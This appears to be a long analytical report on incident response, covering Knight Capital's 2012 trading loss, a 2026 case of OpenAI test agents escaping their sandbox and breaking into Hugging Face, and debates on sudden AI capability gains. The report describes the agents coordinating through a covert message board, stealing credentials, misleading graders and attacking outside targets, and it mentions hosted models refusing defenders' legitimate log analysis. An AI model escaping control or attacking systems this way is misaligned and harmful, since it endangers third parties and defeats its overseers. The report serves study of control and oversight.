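After the market opened, the old program turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. In about 45 minutes, Knight bought 3.5 billion dollars' worth of shares that it didn't want and sold 3.15 billion dollars' worth that it didn't have. It eventually lost more than 460 million dollars on them. The price moved by more than 10 per cent in only 37 of the 154 companies affected, so a pause triggered by a move of that size would not have stopped trading in the other 117.

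Senior staff almost immediately saw positions building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to an order. They couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from, because the account collected several kinds of trades. The monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy, raised no alarms and did not display the limits, so the person watching it had to know them.

That account had a limit of 2 million dollars, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about 2.5 million dollars a second, so even a limit of 100 million dollars would have stopped the program after about 40 seconds if it had automatically blocked further orders. Knight would then have lost about 7 million dollars, assuming losses stayed in the same proportion to the positions. The firm knew how to build such a stop, since it already had automatic shutdowns for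 some of one trading group's strategies.

### The repair that made it worse

Knight relied on its technology staff to find the fault while SMARS kept trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Power Peg was still on those servers, so new customer orders started it there too. The SEC found that this worsened the problem but did not say in its order how much of the loss it caused. If customers' orders were spread evenly across the eight servers, removing the software sent them to Power Peg at eight times the previous rate.

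When a system fails just after an update, engineers usually go back to the previous version, and Knight's staff probably reasoned the same way. Going back works if the update contains the fault, but here the fault was in the server without the update. Operators at Three Mile Island also acted on a reasonable but wrong diagnosis when they trusted a misleading gauge and reduced the emergency cooling.

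Disconnecting SMARS would have worked whichever diagnosis was right. Doing so unnecessarily would have caused fairly little disruption, because the program handled about 1 per cent of American share trading and customers could have waited or used another broker. This made disconnection a good action to authorise in advance. But Knight had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident, and the SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff can repair a system after taking it off the market, when a wrong guess delays the repair but doesn't lose more money in trading.

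### The market access rule

The SEC adopted the rule that Knight broke, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to block erroneous orders and orders that would take the firm past a preset financial limit. Brokers must also describe the controls in writing and review them every year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply.

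Knight fell short on each of these. Its written description was incomplete and in places wrong. In its reviews, Knight never considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive certified in March 2012 only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, wording that the SEC attributed to an unintentional drafting error. The table lists the controls that the SEC found missing at each stage of the failure.

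| When | What happened | Missing control |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Knight moves Power Peg's counter | A test of the old program after the change |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician misses one server | A check by a second technician |
| 1 August, 8:01 to 9:30 | Staff receive 97 error emails | A link between these messages and the monitoring of systems |
| From 9:30 | SMARS sends far more orders than customers have placed | An automatic comparison of orders coming in and going out |
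| From 9:30 | Unwanted positions build up | A firm-wide financial limit that blocks new orders |
| During the failure | Staff remove the new software | Guidance on when to disconnect |

The SEC dated the breach from 14 July 2011 at the latest, when brokers first had to comply with the rule. Knight had therefore been breaking it for more than a year before 1 August 2012, and would have been even if the technician had copied the software correctly. In its order, the SEC described what staff did during the 45 minutes but didn't accuse them of being too slow to find the fault. The breach was the firm's failure to prepare anything for them to use. The case was a settlement with a regulator rather than a judgment in a negligence case, so no court tested the SEC's reasoning.

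SEC (2013) called it the agency's first enforcement action under the rule. Knight paid a penalty of 12 million dollars, less than 3 per cent of what it had already lost. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, limits and incident plans, and to adopt the consultant's recommendations. The loss itself surely deterred other brokers more than the penalty did, although a firm that underestimates the chance of such a failure will underestimate the loss as well.

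Some of the criticism of Knight is arguably hindsight. A second check looks obvious once investigators know which server a technician missed, but the rule didn't mention one, and a broker can't check everything twice. The criticism about the financial limit doesn't depend on hindsight, because the rule expressly required brokers to block orders that exceeded it, and such a limit works against faults that nobody has imagined.

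Knight also had a recent reason to look for such gaps. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used data left over from a weekend test to set prices, and the firm lost nearly 7.5 million dollars. Knight then restricted the hours of the system involved, made it stop quoting after a trade and added an item to a checklist. According to the SEC, these changes were only "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring", and Knight didn't ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

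## The OpenAI agents' intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to do this. They had left the isolated environment where OpenAI was measuring their hacking skills and were looking for the answers to the test. This was a control incident, an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits set for it.

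A team at OpenAI noticed agents getting around their restrictions about six weeks before the intrusion. OpenAI therefore had weeks to prevent it, although the agents moved faster than anyone could follow once they were inside Hugging Face. Knight Capital also had early warning, in emails that began 89 minutes before its faulty program did any harm.

Most of the evidence comes from the two companies. Hugging Face published a short disclosure on 16 July and a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, separately examined how the agents had behaved. OpenAI is the main source for what its staff knew and when.

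### From the first signs to the public disclosure

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an AI system can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off, to find the upper limit of its models' ability, and meant to keep the agents off the internet. Two models carried out the intrusion. A research model never meant for release did most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold, did the rest. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the agents rarely gave up. The agents had found a way to leave one another messages on an internal service, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

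The table combines both companies' accounts. Times are in UTC.

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team notices an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | |
| 27 June | Security monitoring raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | |
| 4 to 7 July | Agents overload the internal service; staff find that agents had taken control of it, rebuild it and resume testing | |
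| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | |
| 11 to 13 July | | Agents break in and spread; staff cut off their access |
| 16 July | | The company discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | Staff contact Hugging Face, as a customer, about OpenAI's own data | |
| 19 July | Monitoring raises an alert at 12:03; staff begin stopping tests at 17:37 | |
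| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials that agents had collected and contact the company | Staff confirm that they had already replaced two of them |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | |

The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets on Hugging Face's live system and copied four private code repositories. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, the only customer content they reached was a set of test solutions in five datasets. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

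Accounts differ on when the companies first spoke. A Reuters investigation by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, puts their first communication about the hack on or around 20 July. OpenAI told Reuters that the article contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't name any. OpenAI's own report mentions the contact on 17 July, when OpenAI was asking as a possible victim. The 20 July conversation was the first in which either side suspected OpenAI's agents.

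That discovery was partly luck. OpenAI's staff had found the credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and that its investigation had turned up the address of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

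OpenAI could reasonably have asked sooner whether its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 5 July, it found that agents in a hacking test had taken over one of its internal services. On 16 July, Hugging Face described its attacker as an autonomous agent that seemed to be built on software for security research. Anyone who knew both facts would have had good reason to check the test logs. From 13 to 19 July, the agents continued to attack OpenAI's own network.

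### How fast the agents moved

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The actions averaged one every 22 seconds over four and a half days, but the pace was uneven. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT firm noze, 7,677 of the actions took place on Saturday 11 July, or one every 11 seconds. The total also includes preparations that the agents made outside Hugging Face's systems.

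Most of the actions failed, Fortune (2026) reported, but the failures made the attack harder to see. Hugging Face's staff had to connect what the company called "thousands of low-signal events" across several systems while the agent kept trying new routes (quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*).

According to Willison, the successful part of the intrusion took under 13 hours, during which the agents went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's system to controlling several clusters (groups of servers that work together). The next table compares this with the other intervals in the case.

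| Interval | Length | Could people have acted in time? |
|---|---|---|
| First observation by an OpenAI team to the intrusion | About six weeks | Yes |
| OpenAI's alert of 27 June to the intrusion | Two weeks | Yes |
| Tests resuming to agents regaining internet access | A day at most | Only if someone was watching closely |
| First secrets leaving Hugging Face to agents sharing them | 26 minutes | Probably not |
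| First code run at Hugging Face to control of several clusters | Under 13 hours | Yes, if a clear alert had reached someone at once |
| OpenAI's alert of 19 July to staff stopping tests | 5 hours 34 minutes | Yes |

The agents extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 on a Saturday and posted credentials to their message board at 05:04. Those 26 minutes were the only period in the intrusion clearly too short for a person to receive an alert, understand it and cut off the right connection. An automatic block might have stopped the agents before they posted the credentials. Keeping the credentials where the attacked program couldn't read them would also have prevented the posting.

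A company can wake an engineer and disconnect a cluster in far less than thirteen hours if it knows that something serious is happening, but Hugging Face had no usable alert.

On 19 July OpenAI was slow to act on an alert. At 14:43, more than two and a half hours after the alert, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's own storage, and at 15:59 they took control of a server in a research cluster. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. They didn't yet know of any connection with Hugging Face, but they didn't need that information to stop a test.

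### Why the early knowledge did not reach the responders

The on-call staff who handled the alert of 27 June got the facts largely right. They traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using an internal service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. They then advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Knowing that the alert came from a hacking test, they may have taken the behaviour for an ordinary part of the test.

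The agents kept using the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July, a public holiday in the United States. Responders investigating the outage the next day found an unauthorised administrator account. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. This was a quick and competent repair of a compromised server, but it closed only one route, and the agents were good at finding others. Some of them came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the message board and the unauthorised internet access were available. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and by 00:06 on 8 July agents had reached the internet again.

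OpenAI says that the existence of the message board and the importance of agents communicating with one another "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July. The team that made the observations in late May knew about both the messages and the internet access, and the on-call staff on 27 June had identified the message board by name or something close to it. But this information didn't reach the people deciding whether to restart.

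Part of the reason is how the company divides its work. OpenAI wrote in its report that this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit its categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. A researcher who sees an agent searching for answers online treats it as cheating, which is common in training, while a security engineer who finds an unauthorised administrator treats it as a break-in and fixes the vulnerability. Only somebody with both reports would have noticed that the agents were cooperating to get out. The amount of data must also have made this harder. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once, and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the results.

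In a post on 26 August, OpenAI admitted that "some early signals identified in our report should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report it published the same day, it said only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which is hardly an admission of fault, since almost any signal could have done so.

Both passages mention hindsight, which is partly fair. In late May nobody had seen a group of AI agents break into another company without instructions, and a few odd messages on an internal service must have been among many oddities that staff saw. OpenAI is much harder to excuse after 5 July, because by then its staff knew that agents in a hacking test had gained administrator control of a system they weren't supposed to attack. Keeping the tests off for another week, until somebody had asked around about earlier signs, would have caused little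 disruption.

OpenAI also already had a tool that might have helped. Models of this kind write out their reasoning as they work, in text called a chain of thought. OpenAI used other AI models to monitor this text in much of its training and internal coding, but not in these evaluations. The reasoning was often plain. One agent wrote that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized", and then cited its goal. The first section raised the worry that an AI system might hide the behaviour that should activate a plan. Some of these agents did try to mislead the automatic graders, but they were open about it in their reasoning, so that text contained plenty of evidence that could have been used to trigger a plan.

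OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is believable, but it is not independent evidence, because OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation specifically to recognise the behaviour in this incident. The next incident may look different. Paging people is also not enough by itself, since an alert reached people on 27 June and they let the test continue.

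### Hugging Face's weekend

The agents moved through Hugging Face's clusters over the weekend of 11–12 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which points to Monday 13 July. The improvements it listed included an alert system in which a serious signal now "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week", something it evidently couldn't count on before.

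Faster paging would have helped only if some signal had been rated serious enough to page someone. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security systems picked up signs of the attack, but nothing raised their priority, and nobody connected them while the attack was going on. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of an outside post-mortem, wrote in an article for SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, that the early probes each fell below the level at which staff would escalate them. Hugging Face eventually detected the attack because it had an AI system sorting through its security data and linking related events.

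Lowering the level for every alert would give staff too many false alarms. Lee instead recommends decoys, such as fake credentials and servers that no legitimate user has reason to touch. Anything that uses one is almost certainly an intruder, so a company can safely wake someone up or automatically cut off a connection after a single event. An agent that tries everything it finds is also fairly likely to try a decoy. OpenAI is adding tripwires of this kind to its own research systems.

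The agents had left pieces of test code in many places, and Hugging Face's responders couldn't tell them apart from real hidden malware. According to Lee, the company therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Rebuilding is expensive, but it was a good decision because, like disconnecting the faulty program at Knight, it works whichever diagnosis is right.

### When AI tools refuse to help responders

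To find out what the agents had taken, Hugging Face had to read through more than 17,000 recorded events, many of them encoded. It first tried leading AI models that other companies sell access to over the internet. The models refused because Hugging Face had to submit many real attack commands, and the models' safety restrictions couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker preparing one. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic.

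Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai has published the model's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Hugging Face ran it on its own machines and wrote that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The analysis sent none of the stolen credentials outside the company, which would have been an advantage even if the hosted models had done the analysis.

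The analysis mattered because a company can only replace the credentials it knows an attacker has. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found just a quarter of the secrets the agents had collected, because they had disguised the rest. Hugging Face didn't need this analysis to cut off the agents' network access, so the refusals probably harmed it less than the weekend did. Refusals could do much more harm in an attack that responders have to understand before they can stop it.

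If AI companies loosened the restrictions for anyone who claimed to be responding to an attack, attackers would make the same claim. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. But the restrictions apply only to those who use hosted models under their normal rules. The attacking agents were running without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and a criminal could use an openly available model.

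Deciding in advance who may use which models avoids most of these problems. An AI company can verify an organisation's identity before an incident and place fewer restrictions on its security staff. OpenAI has a programme for this and announced in an update of 28 July that it had added Hugging Face (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face itself advises choosing a capable model that can be run in-house, and having it checked and ready before an incident. Lee also prefers this, arguing that a procedure for requesting exceptions cannot replace a tool that staff have already tested. For a small organisation without suitable hardware, though, advance approval from a hosted provider may be the only realistic choice. Either way, an incident plan should name the model, and somebody should test it on old attack data to find any refusals before an incident.

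### Thirty minutes to explain an alert

OpenAI's monitors now feed a system that aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most serious alerts page safety, security and research staff at any hour. The main change to OpenAI's response is that those staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if the people it pages don't answer.

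A test now stops unless somebody finds a reason to continue it, which reverses the default in June and July. A pause is a suitable step to authorise in advance because an evaluation paused by mistake loses only some computing time and starts again later.

Under the rule, even if both half-hours had run in full after the 12:03 alert on 19 July, staff would have paused the tests by 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets.

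It would have done much less once the agents were inside Hugging Face. At their pace on 11 July, the agents could take about 320 actions in an hour, and the first stolen credentials were on the message board in less than half an hour. The timing of the alert therefore matters more than the length of the half-hours. The alert has to come when agents leave their permitted environment, before they reach anyone else's, and OpenAI says its monitoring would now raise it at that point.

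There is also a possible loophole if responders treat hacking during a hacking test as normal. The alert of 27 June was accurate, and the staff explained it, but a future responder might class a similar alert as false and let the test run. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate according to their severity, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised communication between agents. Both were present on 27 June, so a firm list would close the loophole.

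The company is also deciding who has the right to pause an activity, isolate systems, notify other organisations and approve a restart. Restarts deserve particular attention because a rule about pausing does not establish when it is safe to start again. Responders found the problem on 5 July and took the damaged service offline that day, but the decision to resume testing two days later proved harmful.

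Stopping an AI system can be slow even after someone has decided to do it. OpenAI began shutting down ExploitGym on 19 July. By 23 July it believed that it had stopped everything involving the family of research models responsible, but on 29 July it found and shut down another copy. It is now building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of task or agent. Until such tools work reliably, a developer that orders a shutdown can't be sure that everything has stopped.

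### The pauses of August and September

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, and OpenAI described the cost and delay to its research as significant. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it restarted that run on 28 August.

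The August pause is weak evidence of whether OpenAI had become quicker at stopping an incident, because it was planned, came well after the investigation had begun, and was partly a response to OpenAI's expectation that its next model would be more dangerous. It does suggest that a developer can interrupt expensive work for several weeks when its leaders think the danger is serious enough. By comparison, in early July OpenAI had interrupted a much cheaper activity for about two days.

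A later incident, on Sunday 20 September, is a better test. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had announced a pause on all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and on their use with tools.

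If this incident prompted the pause, OpenAI halted work across its most capable models within five days of one forbidden query. In July, the agents had internet access for eleven days before staff began stopping even the test they were taking. Stopping work this readily would be a large improvement, though one agent asking a chatbot a question is also far easier to recognise and contain than hundreds of messages between agents in many separate tests.

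The Associated Press instead tied the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, September 2026). If that account is right, OpenAI acted weeks or months after the behaviour that worried it, and the improvement in detection looks much smaller. Both causes may have contributed to the pause.

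Judging whether the 30-minute rule worked on 20 September requires knowing to the minute when the agent got out, when a monitor paged someone, and when the run stopped, not just the dates. Either way, the agent got past the restrictions even after two months of work on isolation, so OpenAI still needed to notice escapes quickly. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

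## GPT-6 Astra and planning for sudden capability gains

OpenAI released the AI model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI judged that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software without human guidance, an ability that, under the company's rules, was grounds for halting development. Astra had no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face, and OpenAI recognised the danger before releasing it. But safeguards take weeks or months to build, so a developer has to anticipate such a gain.

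### From High to Critical in six months

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. It is meant to address harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The cybersecurity thresholds are as follows.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI has to do |
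|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Secure the model during development; have safeguards against misuse before release, and against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

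Early signs appeared in capture-the-flag contests, where players break into practice systems. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*. OpenAI said then that future models could reach the High level in cybersecurity, and it first treated a model as High in February 2026.

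The next step came six months later, on 7 August, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and some expert assessments.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of writing attacks that exploit known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. While working on these, Astra found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. In an expert-led assessment, it also built a web page that broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer.

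This is OpenAI's evidence about its own product. Some outside support came in November, when the company released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity.

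### What OpenAI had ready

OpenAI had no finished rules for a Critical model. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, eleven days after the warning about Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating under essentially the same two criteria as in 2025.

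Whether OpenAI obeyed its rule to halt development is debatable. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused only the internal work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has "specified" Critical safeguards, so one could argue that publishing a list of controls on 7 August ended the obligation on the day it began. On that reading the rule requires almost nothing, because a company can specify safeguards much faster than it can build them. OpenAI did more than that reading requires. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant number of tasks involving Astra and other cyber work were still on hold on 18 August, waiting to move to more secure systems.

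The safeguards against misuse by customers were the most developed, because OpenAI had been strengthening them with each release since February. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, ten of them would have a 59 per cent chance of producing at least one success. OpenAI therefore adds automatic classifiers, which check requests and answers, and applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts. It also gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first, a restriction that a company can impose much faster than it can retrain a model.

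OpenAI's internal protections against the model itself were less advanced. After 7 August, OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, which used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. It also required its strictest isolation for that work. The 2025 framework says that OpenAI will start on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. The company could have specified a Critical standard in February, when it began treating models as High, and spent August applying it.

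Evidence conflicts on how far anyone can rely on Astra's own restraint. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got a worse result with a pre-release version of Astra whose hacking classifiers OpenAI had switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026).

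Both results may be accurate, since the set-ups differed. A model too weak to finish an attack scores well on the institute's test even if it is willing to attack, so part of the increase may reflect greater skill. But a developer planning for an unfamiliar situation should give the institute's result more weight, because OpenAI designed its test around an incident it had already studied.

### Was Astra a jump?

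Astra's most dramatic result was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules players must work out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that people can solve all of the games. When it released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September. The foundation also recorded a score of 99.9 per cent that day when Astra used software features designed by OpenAI, but the lower score is the fair one to compare with the other models' results.

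Scores rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in under six months, but the test was new in March, so there was no earlier trend for Astra to break. Percentages also make steady progress look abrupt, because a score moves slowly near 0 and 100 and quickly in between. Treating the score as a rough chance of success and converting it to odds corrects for this. The odds rose about threefold a month from March to July and at about the same rate from July to September, so Astra continued the extremely fast progress on these games at much the same pace.

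On broader measures, Astra's improvement was close to the recent trend. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150 on it in August 2025 and Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. Epoch estimates the trend since 2024 at 14 to 15 points a year, which is faster than before 2024.

An index of this kind can hide a jump in one field, and the evidence for a jump is stronger in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) found recent models ahead of the earlier trend on its hacking tasks. Progress in hacking ability may have sped up, but that paper came out three months before OpenAI's warning about Astra. Together with the capture-the-flag results of late 2025, it gave OpenAI good reason to expect a model like Astra within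 the year.

The thresholds made the change look more sudden. OpenAI's original framework had four levels, and the 2025 version dropped Low and Medium. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the revision, argues that the lower levels had helped people think of a model's danger as continuous. With two levels, a model can go from just above the High threshold to just below the Critical one without changing category. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but that rating alone doesn't show how close the model was to Critical.

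### The older debate about sudden progress

Researchers were arguing about sudden capability gains long before they had systems to measure. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). If each improvement makes a system better at finding the next one, and further improvements don't get harder too quickly, the system's ability could rise far faster than human researchers could raise it.

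The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI's rate of improvement as the effort and skill applied to improving the system, divided by how hard the system is to improve. The rate rises sharply if the AI supplies much of the effort itself while the difficulty stays level or falls. Bostrom called a rise to superhuman ability within minutes, hours or days a fast takeoff, and concluded that people's fate would then depend on preparations they had already made.

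Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the main argument against expecting sudden gains in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the economy, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. Companies will have spent heavily to get that far, leaving few easy improvements for a single project to find all at once. Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. He called this "slow", although it would be much faster than any economic growth on record.

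Yudkowsky pointed to human evolution, in which a fairly small change from the brains of other apes led to language, science and cities. Christiano answered that evolution did not select apes for their ability to do science, whereas AI developers work directly on the abilities they want. The analogy is therefore weaker for an ability that developers test and train for, such as programming, than for one that appears as a by-product.

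In 2022 Christiano recorded that he gave an AI about an 8 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score. This result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, which is modest evidence for such a broad theory.

Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), from the research group AI Impacts, examined nearly forty technological trends and found ten events that each delivered more than a century's progress at the previous rate. One was the arrival of nuclear weapons, measured by explosive power per unit of weight. The group looked for such jumps where it thought they were likely, so its figures don't show how common they are in technology generally. Some of the jumps came from one very large project, such as an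 oversized ship, in a field with few competitors. AI has many well-funded competitors, which is a reason to expect smaller jumps.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if it was absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. On several tasks, including arithmetic, accuracy stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring produced most of this effect. Many of the tests gave credit only for completely correct answers, and the same models improved smoothly when scored with partial credit.

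Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it completes the task in 11 per cent of attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it completes the task in 60 per cent of attempts. A moderate improvement on single steps therefore looks like a new ability to someone who counts only finished tasks.

Schaeffer and colleagues explain the cause convincingly, but the surprise can still do harm. The owner of a computer system cares whether an attack succeeds, and an attack with nine correct steps out of ten usually fails. It is therefore worth testing the individual steps as well as the whole task, because improvement is visible in the steps earlier.

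OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recently described a similar pattern. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports his figures for log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On OpenAI's main test data, it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37 to 47 per cent. Yet Pachocki associates values below 0.8 with transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and expects more between 0.68 and 0.70.

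Planners could use a forecast like that as a trigger for action before the ability appears. Pachocki acknowledges that the measure doesn't correspond directly to particular tasks, and that letting a model reason at length raises its ability without lowering its perplexity. A planner who watched only perplexity could therefore miss a dangerous gain.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Forecasts from past trends are most likely to fail if AI starts speeding up its own development. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled what would happen after AI had fully automated research on AI software. In their model, progress accelerates even without more computer chips if software efficiency more than doubles each time total research effort doubles. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years' progress within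 one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten. These estimates depend on their judgements about the model's inputs and assume full automation at the start.

Measurements of how much AI helps with actual research are mixed. In a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on their own projects when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. AI has improved a great deal since. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, but the estimate relied on ratings by Claude models. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers'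 original authors rejected both results.

Epoch's index had not clearly accelerated again by September 2026, which suggests that AI was not yet multiplying the overall speed of progress. Such an effect might appear in the index late, though, because models take months to train.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement illustrates how fast a pace of improvement planners might have to handle. One way to reach it is for AI to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustain that pace for several months. At that pace, a company that tested every six months could go through six generations of models between tests.

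### How much can change between two tests

Smooth growth can still surprise a developer that tests too rarely. If an ability doubles every D months and the developer tests it every T months, it multiplies between tests by

growth = 2^(T/D).

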